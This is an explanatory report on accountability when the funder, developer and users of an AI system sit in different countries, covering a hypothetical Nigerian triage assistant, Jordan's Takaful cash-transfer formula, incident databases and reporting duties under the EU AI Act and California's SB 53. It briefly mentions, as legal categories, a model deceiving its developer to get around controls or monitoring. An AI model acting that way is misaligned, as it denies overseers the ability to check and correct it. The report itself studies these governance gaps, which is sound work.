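# Accountability for AI systems when the funder, the developer and the people affected are in different countries

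## Three parties in three countries, and who can call them to account

Many of the AI systems used in poorer countries come from abroad. A development bank or charity in one country pays for the system, a company in a second builds it, and a ministry or clinic in a third uses it on people who had no part in choosing it. When such a system does harm, accountability means that somebody can make those responsible explain what happened, stop the harm and make up for it. Within a single country, institutions such as regulators, ombudsmen and courts do this. When the parties are in three countries, each institution can usually question only some of them, and the applicable rules are a patchwork that legislators and bank boards wrote mostly for other purposes, such as data protection, lending and product safety.

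The funder pays for an AI system that others use. It may be a development bank (a lender that states own jointly, like the World Bank), an aid ministry, a UN agency or a private foundation. The developer builds the system and can change it. The deployer, such as a ministry, clinic or charity, puts it to use. The affected people are those whom the system's outputs help or harm, whether or not they operate it. One example is a woman who loses a benefit because a ministry's software gave her a bad score. One body can fill two roles, as when a ministry writes its own software. The funder has the least settled place in law, and the European Union's 2024 AI Act does not include it among the roles it regulates.

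### How the money and the software travel

A development bank typically lends to a government, which then builds or buys a system. The loan agreement binds the bank and the state, and a separate contract binds the state and the developer. The World Bank helped fund Serbia's welfare registry this way. The people affected are not party to either agreement, but they can at least petition or sue their own government.

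A foundation more often pays a foreign company directly to serve users in a third country. Clinics or schools there get the product free or nearly free, so the company has to please the foundation rather than them. A clinic that pays nothing cannot threaten to take its money elsewhere. The foundation can move its funding, but it follows the work through progress reports and has no direct contact with patients.

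Sometimes there is no funder. A company offers a chatbot or phone app to anyone who can download it, and its only legal tie to its users is the terms of service they accept. There may be no separate deployer either, and so no local body to keep records or take complaints.

Suppose a company in California makes a triage assistant, software that sorts patients by urgency, and a Dutch foundation pays for its use in a group of Nigerian clinics. A nurse types in a patient's symptoms, and the assistant advises her to send the patient home, call a doctor or refer the patient to hospital. Because the advice is sometimes wrong, some patients go home with an illness that needed treatment that day.

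The case is invented but plausible. Oweke's *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* describes cancer-detection algorithms that misdiagnose patients across the Global South because their training data came from high-income countries and left out darker skin tones and different disease profiles. Oweke is a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who earlier negotiated on AI at the United Nations for a bloc of 134 developing countries. A triage model trained mostly on data from American patients could make similar errors, for instance by giving too little weight to malaria.

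Funders are also about to pay for many more such tools. The World Bank (2026) launched its first digital strategy in Seoul on 20 October 2026, with four priorities: connectivity, affordable devices and data, digital services and skills, and readiness for AI. Under the last of these, the Bank promotes "small AI", meaning tools for one specific task that suit local conditions, such as support for health workers. The safeguards for all four priorities include data privacy, cybersecurity and protection against fraud. None of these would detect bad advice from an assistant that keeps its data safe. Paul (2026), in *World Bank launches first digital strategy to expand internet access*, also reports a plan for shared, pay-as-you-go AI computing, beginning in Africa and Latin America. The Asian Development Bank has a digital strategy for 2026 to 2030 that also includes AI, according to Digital Watch's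 *Asian Development Bank launches digital transformation strategy focused on AI and inclusion*.

It is harder to say how many AI systems foreign funders already pay for. The World Bank's *Making AI Work for All* (2026) reports that the Bank's online AI Repository holds more than 100 uses of AI from more than 65 countries. Governments, practitioners and researchers can all contribute examples, so the repository is evidence of how widely such systems have spread, not of how many the Bank financed. The Bank does support an AI mathematics tutor in Ghana, which pupils reach over WhatsApp on basic phones at a cost of about five dollars each. Even that small project runs through a messaging service owned by Meta, an American company. The Bank's total digital lending stands at a record US$6 billion, according to its web page *Digital and AI* (2024, updated October 2026), but that sum includes broadband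 and other projects with no AI in them.

The World Bank does not expect most borrowers to build their own large models. Its *World Development Report 2026* advises them to adopt AI from elsewhere and adapt it to local languages, data and institutions, while avoiding deeper dependence on any single supplier. This seems economically sensible, but it means that the developer, the one party able to correct a faulty model, will often be in another country.

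### Making rules, judging cases, enforcing decisions

A state's legal power is called its jurisdiction, and a state can have one part of it without another. Kamminga (2020), in *Extraterritoriality*, an entry in an encyclopedia of international law, distinguishes the authority to make rules, to decide disputes and to make people comply. States have a fair amount of freedom to make rules about events abroad, and to let their courts hear cases about them, if they have a sufficient connection to those events. States can dispute what counts as sufficient. Many accept that foreign conduct with substantial effects on their own territory qualifies, but they disagree about exactly what that principle covers.

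Enforcement is much more restricted. The leading authority is still the *Lotus* judgment of 1927, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice considered whether Turkey could try a Frenchman over a collision on the high seas that killed Turkish nationals. The court held that a state "may not exercise its power in any form" on another state's territory unless a treaty or a customary rule permits it. Kamminga finds the case peculiar in several ways, such as the court's president having to break a tie with his casting vote, but regards this rule as uncontroversial.

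Nigeria can make rules for the Californian company but has no power to enforce them in California. The *Nigeria Data Protection Act, 2023* applies even to a company that is neither based nor operating in Nigeria if it processes the personal data of someone who is there. The Act therefore covers the Californian company if it receives the patients' symptoms under their names. The Nigeria Data Protection Commission, the country's data protection authority, can then order witnesses to attend and demand documents. If it finds a violation, it can order the company to compensate the patient and impose a penalty of up to 2 percent of annual revenue or a fixed sum in naira, whichever is greater. It can also search premises with a judge's warrant and a law enforcement officer. Patients can sue for damages themselves.

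These powers are effective against a company with an office in Lagos. If the company's staff, servers and bank accounts are in California, the warrant is useless, because the *Lotus* judgment doesn't allow a Nigerian officer to search an office in San Francisco. The penalty also has little effect unless the company chooses to pay or an American authority agrees to help.

Nigeria can still order the clinics to stop using the assistant, because they are on its soil. It cannot, from there, seize the company's logs, have the model corrected or collect the money. The Act is also limited to personal data, so wrong medical advice comes under it only to the extent that the company broke a data rule as well.

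### Where rules exist and whether they bind

Many states have few AI rules that they could enforce even at home. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, by Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, scored 135 countries from 0 to 100 on how well their governments protect people as AI spreads. The average was 35, with 55 for the Global North (developed economies under a United Nations classification) and 27 for the Global South.

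Government policy on AI makes up 60 percent of each country's score and civil society activity 10 percent. The other 30 percent comes from background conditions such as the rule of law and consumer protection, so part of the gap between 55 and 27 probably has nothing to do with AI. The share of rules that are binding is a better measure here. Where a law, policy or strategy covered one of the areas under review, it was non-binding in 78 percent of cases in the Global South and 42 percent in the Global North. Of 215 recent frameworks that Adams and colleagues examined, 164 were non-binding. A patient cannot enforce a non-binding framework in court, though a government can use one to set priorities.

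Even this comparison makes the North look somewhat better than it is. Of the 76 gains in enforceable protection between the index's first and second editions, 51 came from the EU AI Act, which was counted once for each member state and policy area it covered. Some countries outside Europe also have binding rules. Ethiopia's 2024 data protection proclamation gives people the right to contest decisions made by a machine alone, and the Kyrgyz Republic's 2025 Digital Code lets them appeal to a regulator or a court.

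In the index, only 26 percent of countries had a framework for fair and accountable purchasing of AI by public bodies, and only 18 percent had one that requires government to disclose the algorithmic systems it uses. These are two of the lower figures in the index, and both bear directly on systems that a government buys with borrowed money. Where neither framework exists, a person may have no way to learn that software was used in a decision about her. The data end in September 2025 and do not cover the conduct of companies, so the index shows what governments had put in place at home but little about their power over a developer abroad.

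Nigeria's National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill would make the National Information Technology Development Agency the country's AI regulator, according to IAPP's *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation*. Techpoint Africa reported that the agency could demand documentation and block systems that break the rules, and that the bill classes health diagnostics as high-risk. Techpoint Africa expected the bill to pass in March 2026, but it was still not law on 9 July, when THISDAY published *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (2026).

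Writers on the subject differ over how far companies exploit these gaps on purpose. Venturini and Meira (2026), both of the digital rights organisation Derechos Digitales, argue in *From the AI Accountability Gap to a Global Accountability Infrastructure* that companies rely on having no legal presence in certain countries and seek out the jurisdictions with the least demanding rules. They name no company that picked a country for this reason, so their claim about intent is unproven. Oweke puts more weight on the lack of shared standards, and attributes many harms to that and not only to bad faith. The motive hardly matters to the patients. The triage company may have no office in Nigeria simply because it never needed one, but the Commission's warrant is no more useful in that case than if the company had stayed away on purpose.

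### What it takes to hold someone to account

In the triage case, four things have to happen. Somebody has to notice that the assistant is sending sick people home, and somebody has to report it to a body that can act. That body has to judge what went wrong and who was responsible. Then somebody has to repair the harm by withdrawing the tool, correcting the model or paying the families. A failure at one step usually stops the rest, although a company that spots its own mistake can fix it without an outside judgment.

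The means of doing these things lie in different hands:

- The company holds the model. Nobody else can correct it, and nobody else is likely to see the same error turning up in several clinics at once.
- The clinics hold the records: who came in, what the nurse typed, what advice came back and whether the patient returned.
- The foundation holds the money. It can suspend the grant or insist on an audit, and because that power comes from a contract it does not depend on any state's jurisdiction.
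- The patients and their families hold the evidence of harm, since they know who got worse at home.

No one party has enough information to work out what went wrong. A mother knows that her son nearly died but perhaps not that software advised the nurse. The clinic can see the advice but does not know why the model gave it, while the company can study the model but never learns what happened after the patient left. Who holds which information also depends on where the assistant runs. The company has its own copy of what the nurses typed if the assistant runs on its servers, but may have nothing if it runs offline on a tablet.

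Venturini and Meira observe that affected communities are usually the first to identify harms of this sort, and that they often have the least access to remedies or representation. In the triage case the families, or someone acting for them, could ask any of the following to answer:

- the clinics and their staff, before a Nigerian court or the health authorities that oversee them;
- any Nigerian ministry or agency that approved the assistant;
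- the Californian company, before the Nigeria Data Protection Commission, a Nigerian court, or a court or regulator in the United States;
- the Dutch foundation, through its own complaints procedure if it has one, or before a Dutch court;
- the maker of the underlying model, if the Californian company rents one from a larger firm and built the assistant on top of it.

Of all these, the clinic may be the only one whose name the families know.

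## How a harm is noticed

A family that loses a benefit because of a formula usually learns only that it has lost the benefit. It does not see its score or the cut-off, and a refusal that a program generated looks like one that an official wrote. The message also does not name the foreign bank that financed the system or the company that handles its data. The family may suspect a mistake, but it cannot tell what kind it was or who made it.

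Jordan is a well-documented case. In May 2019 its government launched Takaful, a cash transfer programme for poor households, since renamed the Unified Cash Transfer programme. World Bank loans helped start the programme and later expand it during the pandemic. A state agency, the National Aid Fund, runs it. Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) describes how the agency tells households it rejects, by text message or online notice, that they are "not among the poorest".

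People who received that notice had to guess at the reason. Fourteen of those who spoke to Human Rights Watch distrusted the selection, and nine of them blamed corruption or connections, which the organisation could not verify. A woman in East Amman, whom it calls Fatima, probably guessed better. She had received emergency payments in 2020, but the agency refused her three times after that. She suspected this was because her husband is Egyptian, since Jordanian women generally cannot pass their citizenship on to husbands or children. She appealed online, and the agency upheld its decision without explaining it. The agency later confirmed to the investigators that it counts only the Jordanian members of a household, so her family of six counted as one person.

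### Seventy interviews in Jordan

Human Rights Watch held 70 interviews between October 2021 and April 2023, 36 of them with individuals or families who had applied to Takaful. It also analysed 395 posts and comments from two Facebook groups, read World Bank loan documents and put questions to the agency, the Bank and other donors. Some useful witnesses worked in maktabehs, stationery shops that fill in online applications for a fee. A shop assistant who has helped dozens of applicants can see the same problem recur, whereas a family sees only its own refusal.

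The agency selects households in two stages. It first checks basic conditions, such as whether a Jordanian citizen heads the household, against a registry that links the records of 37 government bodies. It then estimates each household's income from 57 indicators, ranks the households and pays the poorest until the places run out. More than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places in the first half of 2022.

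The investigators found that several indicators were poor guides to hardship. Families in al-Burbaita, a poor southern village, use old cars to fetch water, and owning a car lowered their chances even if they could not afford diesel. High electricity use also counted against applicants, although badly insulated flats cost more to heat, and a 2020 study of Amman found that almost 75 percent of the low-to-middle-income households surveyed lived in such flats.

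The online form caused a different kind of error. Applicants said it rejected them if their living costs exceeded their income, while the agency said it allowed a gap of about 20 percent. Ten people told the investigators that they had altered their figures to get through. One of them, a laid-off pharmacist's assistant in Zarqa, declared 300 dinars a month that he did not have. The agency uses declared income whenever it is higher than its own estimate, so an inflated figure can only hurt the applicant.

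### How a formula refuses the wrong family

Suppose an agency uses a formula that estimates monthly income per person as 70 dinars, plus 35 if the household owns a car, plus its electricity and water bill, minus 5 for each child. The agency pays every household whose estimate is below 100 dinars.

| Household | Real income per person | Car | Bill | Children | Estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
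| A | 80 | none | 20 | 2 | 80 | pays, rightly |
| B | 75 | old pickup | 25 | 3 | 115 | refuses, wrongly |
| C | 130 | none | 25 | 0 | 95 | pays, wrongly |
| D | 160 | new car | 35 | 1 | 135 | refuses, rightly |

Household B is the poorest of the four. Its pickup raises its estimate from 80 dinars to 115. The weight on cars may be accurate on average, since car owners are generally better off, and still be wrong for B. If B registers the pickup in A's name, B gets the money and A loses it. People in al-Burbaita do something similar, and one local activist said he had six or seven of his neighbours' cars in his name.

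The usual measure of this failure is the exclusion error, the share of eligible households that are refused. Suppose 1,000 households apply, and 200 of them are eligible because they really live on less than 100 dinars a person. The agency pays 180 households, of which 120 are eligible. It has refused the other 80 eligible households, so the exclusion error is 80/200, or 40 percent. Yet an official could truthfully report that the formula is 86 percent accurate, because the agency made the right decision in 860 of the 1,000 cases. Even refusing every household would be 80 percent accurate, because 800 of the applicants are ineligible.

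The cut-off matters as much as the weights. If money runs short and the agency lowers the cut-off so that 30 of the 120 lose their payments, the exclusion error rises to 110/200, or 55 percent. Jordan made a similar cut in 2022. *Harnessing Administrative Data for Impact* (Janz and Nimeh, 2025) reports that households with up to 123 dinars per person were supposed to qualify, but the limit was lowered to 119.2, partly for lack of funds.

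The size of the exclusion error also depends on who counts as eligible. Human Rights Watch's *Jordan Should Take Social Protection All the Way* (2023) compares about 580,000 households below the national poverty line in 2022 with the 120,000 that the programme was expected to reach. Even with a perfect formula, at least 460,000 poor households, or 79 percent, would have gone without this benefit, though other programmes reached some of them. Human Rights Watch therefore wants Jordan to replace the ranking with universal benefits, such as payments for all children. The Bank holds that targeting the poorest is one of the most cost-effective options for a government with little money. Under targeting, a refused family can ask the agency to correct wrong data, but it has no error to point to if the budget was too small to include it.

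The agency could not identify the 80 families in the invented example from its own records, which contain 820 refusals that look alike. Someone would have to visit refused households and measure what they live on. According to Janz and Nimeh, Jordan's agency visits qualifying households to verify their data but often does not visit those far above the eligibility line. Its staff are therefore more likely to catch a wrongly paid family than a wrongly refused one.

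The interviews also could not show how often the formula wrongly excluded people. The seventy people interviewed were not a representative sample, and several applicants believed, but did not know, that a car or a shop was the reason they did not get the benefit. Human Rights Watch did establish that the formula had particular faults and that people in real hardship were missing out.

### The replies, and the formula in print

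The World Bank replied that Takaful was among the most redistributive and cost-effective anti-poverty programmes in Jordan. It estimates in a fact sheet that the programme reduced poverty by 1.4 percentage points in 2021. That is a substantial effect, but it is a national average, so the programme could still have wrongly refused many applicants.

The agency replied that only owning a car under five years old or a business valued at 3,000 dinars or more could by itself exclude a household, and that about a quarter of recipients owned cars. It refused to disclose the full list of indicators and their weights, which it called "constantly changing". Human Rights Watch showed the government's technical description to two researchers at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and neither could tell from it what kind of algorithm the agency was using.

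Janz and Nimeh, who evaluated the programme in cooperation with the agency, published a version of the formula in an appendix to their December 2025 paper. It has 44 weights, 11 filters that exclude a household outright, and the cut-off of 119.2 dinars per person a month. The number of weights does not match the 57 indicators, perhaps because the agency counts them differently or has changed the formula. Like the invented formula, it is a weighted sum. Its weights come from a 2017–18 household survey, and it is much simpler than most of what people now call AI.

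Because the weights are published, anyone can check the earlier claims. Owning one car adds 0.71 to a household's total, and the car's age reduces that amount, but never to zero. For a 40-year-old car, such as one that a refused applicant in al-Burbaita owned, about 0.12 remains. If the total is the logarithm of income, as in most such models, the formula estimates that family's income to be about 13 percent higher than that of an identical family without a car.

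The agency also told the investigators that a household headed by a woman was more likely to qualify than an identical one headed by a man. Under the printed weights, it is less likely to qualify. A female head adds 0.12, and the deductions for being single, divorced or widowed are all smaller than that. The agency may have used different weights when it made the statement, but nobody outside the agency could have tested the statement at the time.

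Fatima's refusals also become easier to understand. The agency divides the higher of estimated and declared income by the size of the household. Her family had 300 dinars a month, which is 50 dinars each for six people, far below the cut-off, but 300 if the household is counted as one person, far above it. Fatima could not have worked this out, because she knew neither the formula nor the cut-off.

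The World Bank says that applicants can see their score and the reasons for exclusion, and can have wrong data corrected. This is hard to reconcile with Fatima's unexplained appeal. In any case, she would not have learned from a score of 300 that her husband and children were missing from the calculation.

Keeping the weights secret prevents some gaming, but it also hides mistakes. Applicants who knew the weights could arrange their affairs to fit, which is a reasonable argument for secrecy. Janz and Nimeh rely on that secrecy because their statistical method requires that households cannot easily place themselves just below the cut-off. But some gaming happens anyway, since applicants already guess that cars count and act on the guess.

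In 2023 the Bank was working with the agency to refine the formula and, according to Human Rights Watch, expected to publish an evaluation that July. Janz and Nimeh note that a revision was still under way in the summer of 2024, and it is unclear whether new weights have taken effect. They recommend ranking households on the model's estimate alone, without comparing it with declared income, partly to reduce reporting errors.

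The World Bank's *Jordan's National Aid Fund Cash Transfer Program* (2024) describes a government plan to extend the registry behind the ranking to five more services, including health insurance and energy support. Ammon News' *World Bank disburses $111mln to Jordan's Social Protection Program* reports that the government expected to launch a new social registry by June 2026. A family could soon lose several benefits at once because of one wrong entry in its record.

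### People report what monitors miss

Companies that run AI services use automated monitors, which raise an alarm when a service fails or behaves oddly. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents in generative AI cloud services at Microsoft. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites this finding.

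Most of those incidents were technical faults and not harms to the public, with infrastructure as the main cause, so the percentage doesn't carry over to welfare or medicine. But the conditions for automatic detection are unusually good there, because a failing server leaves traces that a monitor can pick up. When a formula refuses a poor family, every part of the computer system has worked, so nothing sets off an alarm. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that some incidents, especially those with diffuse effects, are detected only through reports from the people affected.

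Detecting harm depends partly on whether people can report it. Suppose a Californian company accepts error reports about its triage assistant only through a web form in English, and the mother of a boy who was wrongly sent home speaks only Hausa. She cannot use the form. The clinic's nurse could, but only if the nurse hears that the boy got worse. If neither of them reports the error, the company receives no complaints from that clinic and may conclude that the assistant works well there.

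Most applicants in Jordan did not use the existing channels, even though language was not an obstacle. In a 2020 survey by the agency and UNICEF, 75 percent of applicants did not know that they could give feedback or complain about registration, and 67 percent had never heard of the helpline. Those who did know of it were still enough to overwhelm it. The agency received about 100,000 appeals between January and October 2022, which it attributed to tighter rules, and a call centre with 13 operators was taking almost 30,000 calls a month, or about 2,300 per operator.

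Those appeals were probably the country's best evidence of exclusion error. To use them that way, someone would have had to sort them by cause and notice, for example, how many came from women with foreign husbands. The agency cited a response rate of 98 percent, which doesn't show whether anyone looked for patterns in the appeals.

### What incident databases add and miss

Takaful eventually became Incident 546 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which an AI system has allegedly caused harm or nearly done so. The database's *Report 3162* (2023) reproduces the summary of *Automated Neglect*. The Intercept's *Algorithm Used in Jordanian World Bank Aid Program Stiffs the Poorest* (2023) covered the findings on the day of their release. A researcher or regulator abroad can find the case in the database without knowing anything about Jordan. But the programme had been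 running for four years before the investigators published, and the database records the whole programme as one incident, without separate entries for the 100,000 appeals of 2022.

The other large collection is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. The AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents. It relies on submissions, which human editors check, and most of them came from 123 named contributors. The OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, meaning events that could plausibly have led to harm. It gathers news articles automatically and sorts them with language models. Because it groups articles only within a four-day window, a story that the press returns to months later can appear as a new incident,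 so the larger total includes some duplicates.

Both collections rely mainly on news, and Mengesha and colleagues find that they over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent slow, diffuse harm. For a case to be included, someone must detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, record it and pass the record to somebody who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the case must fit its definition of an incident, which is usually broader than a legal one.

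The losses at each filter multiply. Suppose a harm has a 90 percent chance of passing each of the six filters in one country and a 50 percent chance in another. If the filters are independent, about 53 percent of cases from the first country (0.9 to the sixth power) and about 1.6 percent from the second reach the database. With the same amount of harm in both countries, the database would list about 34 times as many incidents for the first, so a government would be wrong to read the second country's low count as evidence of safety.

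Counts of reported incidents can mislead even where the press is plentiful and writes in English. Mengesha and colleagues studied how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when American users sought support. The AI Incident Database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. From figures published by OpenAI and others, the researchers estimated that chatbots responded this way in 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Conversations in which users sought such support rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went wrong fell from about 60 to 33 percent. These estimates are rough because they apply data on ChatGPT to every chatbot. Still, the database captured only a tiny part of the problem, and its entries rose sixfold while conversations became safer on average.

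### Who is able to investigate

If databases depend on news, someone first has to make the harm public. ICAAD, a human rights organisation, lists cases in which outsiders did so. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare payments with averaged annual income and raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people. In 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised that it did not comply with the legislation, yet it ran until November 2019 and ended only after a legal aid body challenged it in court. In the Netherlands, journalists, lawyers and the parents themselves exposed a system that had wrongly accused around 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud.

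ICAAD argues from this that funders should pay for civil society monitoring. It has an interest in that conclusion, and such a list would never include errors that an agency found and quietly fixed. Robodebt is still hard to dismiss, because the government had the legal advice and carried on. The Australian and Dutch victims also had an advantage over most people in the three-country cases, because the agency, the courts and the newspapers were all in their own country.

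Groups elsewhere have less expertise and information to draw on. A Nigerian respondent to a survey by CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society organisations, described a severe shortage of local experts who could audit proprietary AI systems for bias. Without them, the respondent said, groups could not credibly challenge powerful deployers. Auditing the triage assistant would require someone who could test the model on Nigerian patients' records and defend the results against the company's engineers. CIVICUS's *Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance* also reports that 45 percent of respondents said deployers' lack of openness about when and how they use AI was an obstacle, and 38 percent said the same of developers' secrecy about how the systems work.

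Money is also short. A researcher who works on India told CIVICUS that funders readily pay for work that makes AI safer or helps regulate it, but lose interest when someone asks whether a welfare office needs AI at all. Others feared that the government would intimidate or de-register them if they criticised its systems, and groups with that fear may hesitate even to collect the stories of refused families. An international organisation such as Human Rights Watch faces less of that risk but can study only a few programmes. Human Rights Watch began its interviews about Takaful more than two years after the programme started.

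## Incident-reporting rules and whether a report crosses a border

Four years passed between the launch of Jordan's formula and the publication of its faults. A reporting law can shorten such delays by requiring those who build or run a system to report harm, as airlines and drug makers already must. Such laws are new for AI, and few countries have one. Under these laws, a developer reports to an authority in the place that passed them, and no law clearly requires anyone to warn a foreign country where the harm happened.

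### What counts as an incident

The OECD has the broadest official definition. As Sidhu and colleagues set it out, an AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or damage to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure, such as power or water supply;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
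- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The OECD counts plausible harm that has not occurred as a hazard, as it does in its monitor. None of this is binding, though the OECD hopes governments will adopt it.

The EU AI Act uses a narrower category, the "serious incident", because it triggers a legal duty. It covers a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The list omits harm to communities, and near misses do not count.

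California's SB 53, a 2025 law, applies only to developers of frontier models, meaning models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Only a handful of companies qualify. They must report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four events:

- someone gains access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
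- a catastrophic risk becomes real and does harm;
- the developer loses control of the model, and death or injury results;
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

SB 53's deception clause requires no victim, so the law covers one kind of event before any harm occurs. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 2027, adopts California's definition. An earlier version of the act tied its definition to disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did a billion dollars of damage.

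The definitions give different answers for the cases in the previous sections:

| Event | OECD | EU AI Act | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| A child dies after the triage assistant advises sending him home | incident | serious incident | does not count |
| The assistant gives the same advice, but the nurse ignores it and the child recovers | hazard | does not count | does not count |
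| A benefits formula wrongly refuses a poor family | incident if it violates the family's rights | serious incident only if it breaches EU law on fundamental rights | does not count |
| A frontier model deceives its developer's monitors and nobody is hurt | hazard at most | does not count | counts if it materially raises catastrophic risk |

EU law does not bind Jordan's National Aid Fund. Fatima's refusals could therefore be an incident in the OECD's sense, but they could not breach the EU obligations that the Act refers to. The category of incidents that breach those obligations is hard to apply even inside the EU. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* that it has no measurable test, so a company under time pressure has to settle a question of law before it knows whether to report.

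There is a good case for reporting near misses. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries routinely collect them. For every child who dies after bad triage advice, a nurse or mother has probably saved several others, and reports of those cases would reveal the fault sooner. But language models make small mistakes constantly, and an authority that received reports of them all would learn little. A duty limited to errors that could have killed or seriously injured someone seems workable. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found no binding duty to report near misses in any of the twenty jurisdictions it studied, including the EU.

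### Article 73, step by step

The EU has the most detailed reporting duty. It applies to high-risk AI systems, which are either safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, or tools for sensitive purposes that the Act lists. The list includes deciding who receives public benefits and sorting emergency patients. The Act calls the developer the "provider". Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 73*, together with the deployer's duties in Article 26, a report proceeds as follows:

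1. A deployer, such as a hospital, notices a serious incident. It must tell the provider immediately, and then the authorities.
2. The provider checks whether its system caused the harm. It must report as soon as it establishes a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one.
3. It sends the report to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, in the member state where the incident occurred. The latest date is 15 days after the provider became aware of the incident. For a death the limit is 10 days, and suspicion of a link is enough. For serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach that is widespread across member states, the limit is 2 days. An incomplete first report is acceptable if time is short.
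4. The provider investigates, assesses the risk and corrects the system. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.
5. The authority takes appropriate measures, such as a recall, within seven days of receiving the report. It must also notify the European Commission at once, and it must inform the national bodies that protect fundamental rights if the incident concerns those rights.

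Suppose a clinic in Rotterdam uses the triage assistant in 2028, and a child it sent home dies. If the company learns of the death on 6 March, it must report it by 16 March. If the child had survived with a serious injury, the deadline would be 21 March. An authority that receives the report on 16 March must act by 23 March.

The company might send this report under another law. Diagnostic software often counts as a medical device in the EU, and for such devices Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights. Deaths and injuries are reported under the older medical device rules, which set the same deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days.

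The time limits depend on somebody becoming aware of the harm, so a company that never learns what happened to patients after they left the clinic misses no deadline by not reporting. The deployer's duty to inform the provider is meant to close this gap, but it works only if the clinic connects a patient's death with the software.

The evidence rule in the fourth step would matter a great deal in Nigeria. After a fatal error, a developer will naturally want to fix the model quickly. This is good for the next patient, but it may also destroy the only version that an investigator could test. Article 73 requires the company to inform the authorities before it makes such a change inside the EU, but does not stop it from replacing the model in the Nigerian clinics the same day.

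### A duty in force with almost nothing to apply to

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026, and the changes entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. It postpones the main rules on high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its stated reasons include delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

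Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act from the postponed provisions and has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, so Schwab and colleagues count it as binding and in force. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU postponed Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. The most natural reading is that a developer has no system to report on under Article 73 until December 2027. A regulator could argue that a system plainly on the high-risk list already counts, but it would be enforcing a category whose legal definition does not yet apply.

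The rules cover a high-risk system that was on the market before the new dates only if its developer significantly changes its design afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed. A European ministry that bought a benefits formula in 2025 and left it unchanged could therefore run it for almost four more years before anyone had to report its errors under the Act.

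Article 73 of the EU AI Act required the European Commission to issue guidance on incident reporting by August 2025, but the Commission did not publish a draft for consultation until that September. Its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists an early warning system for harmful patterns and clear accountability for providers among the aims of reporting.

### When the harm is outside the EU

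Under Article 2, the EU AI Act covers providers that put AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are, and deployers located in the EU. It also covers providers and deployers elsewhere if people use the system's output in the EU. Importers, distributors, manufacturers that sell AI under their own name as part of a product, and the representatives that foreign providers must appoint have duties too. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended text.

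The EU AI Act does not list funders among the parties it covers. The Dutch foundation is in the EU, but it is not a deployer because it does not use the assistant. It could become a provider only if it had a system developed and supplied it in the EU under its own name, even free of charge. A European foundation can therefore pay for a high-risk system in Nigeria without acquiring any duty under the Act.

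If the Californian company supplies its assistant only to Nigerian clinics, the Act does not apply to it either, since the advice is used in Nigeria. If the company also sells the assistant to clinics in the EU, it is a provider, and Article 73 requires it to report "any serious incident" to the authorities of "the Member States where that incident occurred". The words "any serious incident" could on their own include a death in Kano, but Nigeria is not a member state, so there would be no authority to receive the report. According to Freshfields, another law firm, the draft guidance tells a company that does not know where an incident happened to use the deployer's business location, which for a Nigerian clinic is still Nigeria. A court would probably conclude that the company had no duty to report the death.

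The 2026 amendments have, perhaps by accident, made a different answer possible for some companies. They put the AI Office, part of the European Commission, in charge of systems built on a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) from the same developer. Under the new Article 75(1a), these developers report "any serious incidents to the AI Office". The deadlines in Article 73 still apply, but its first paragraph, which ties the report to the place of the incident, does not. Read literally, the new rule covers a death in Nigeria if the company also sells the assistant in the EU.

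The argument against this literal reading is that the amendment was meant only to change who receives the report, which is how Schwab and colleagues describe it. In its favour, an early warning system works better if it includes reports from abroad, because the error that killed a child in Kano may be about to occur in Rotterdam. It seems to me that the literal reading is the better policy but that a court is less likely to adopt it. Even if a court did, it would not help if the assistant is a medical device, because the AI Office is not in charge of those.

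Article 55 raises a similar question. It already applies to the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", and requires them to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. It does not limit this duty to incidents in the EU, so if the triage company rents such a model, the model's maker might have to report a death in Nigeria. The maker would first have to hear of the death, and the clinic probably does not know whose model it is using.

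### The triage case under each law

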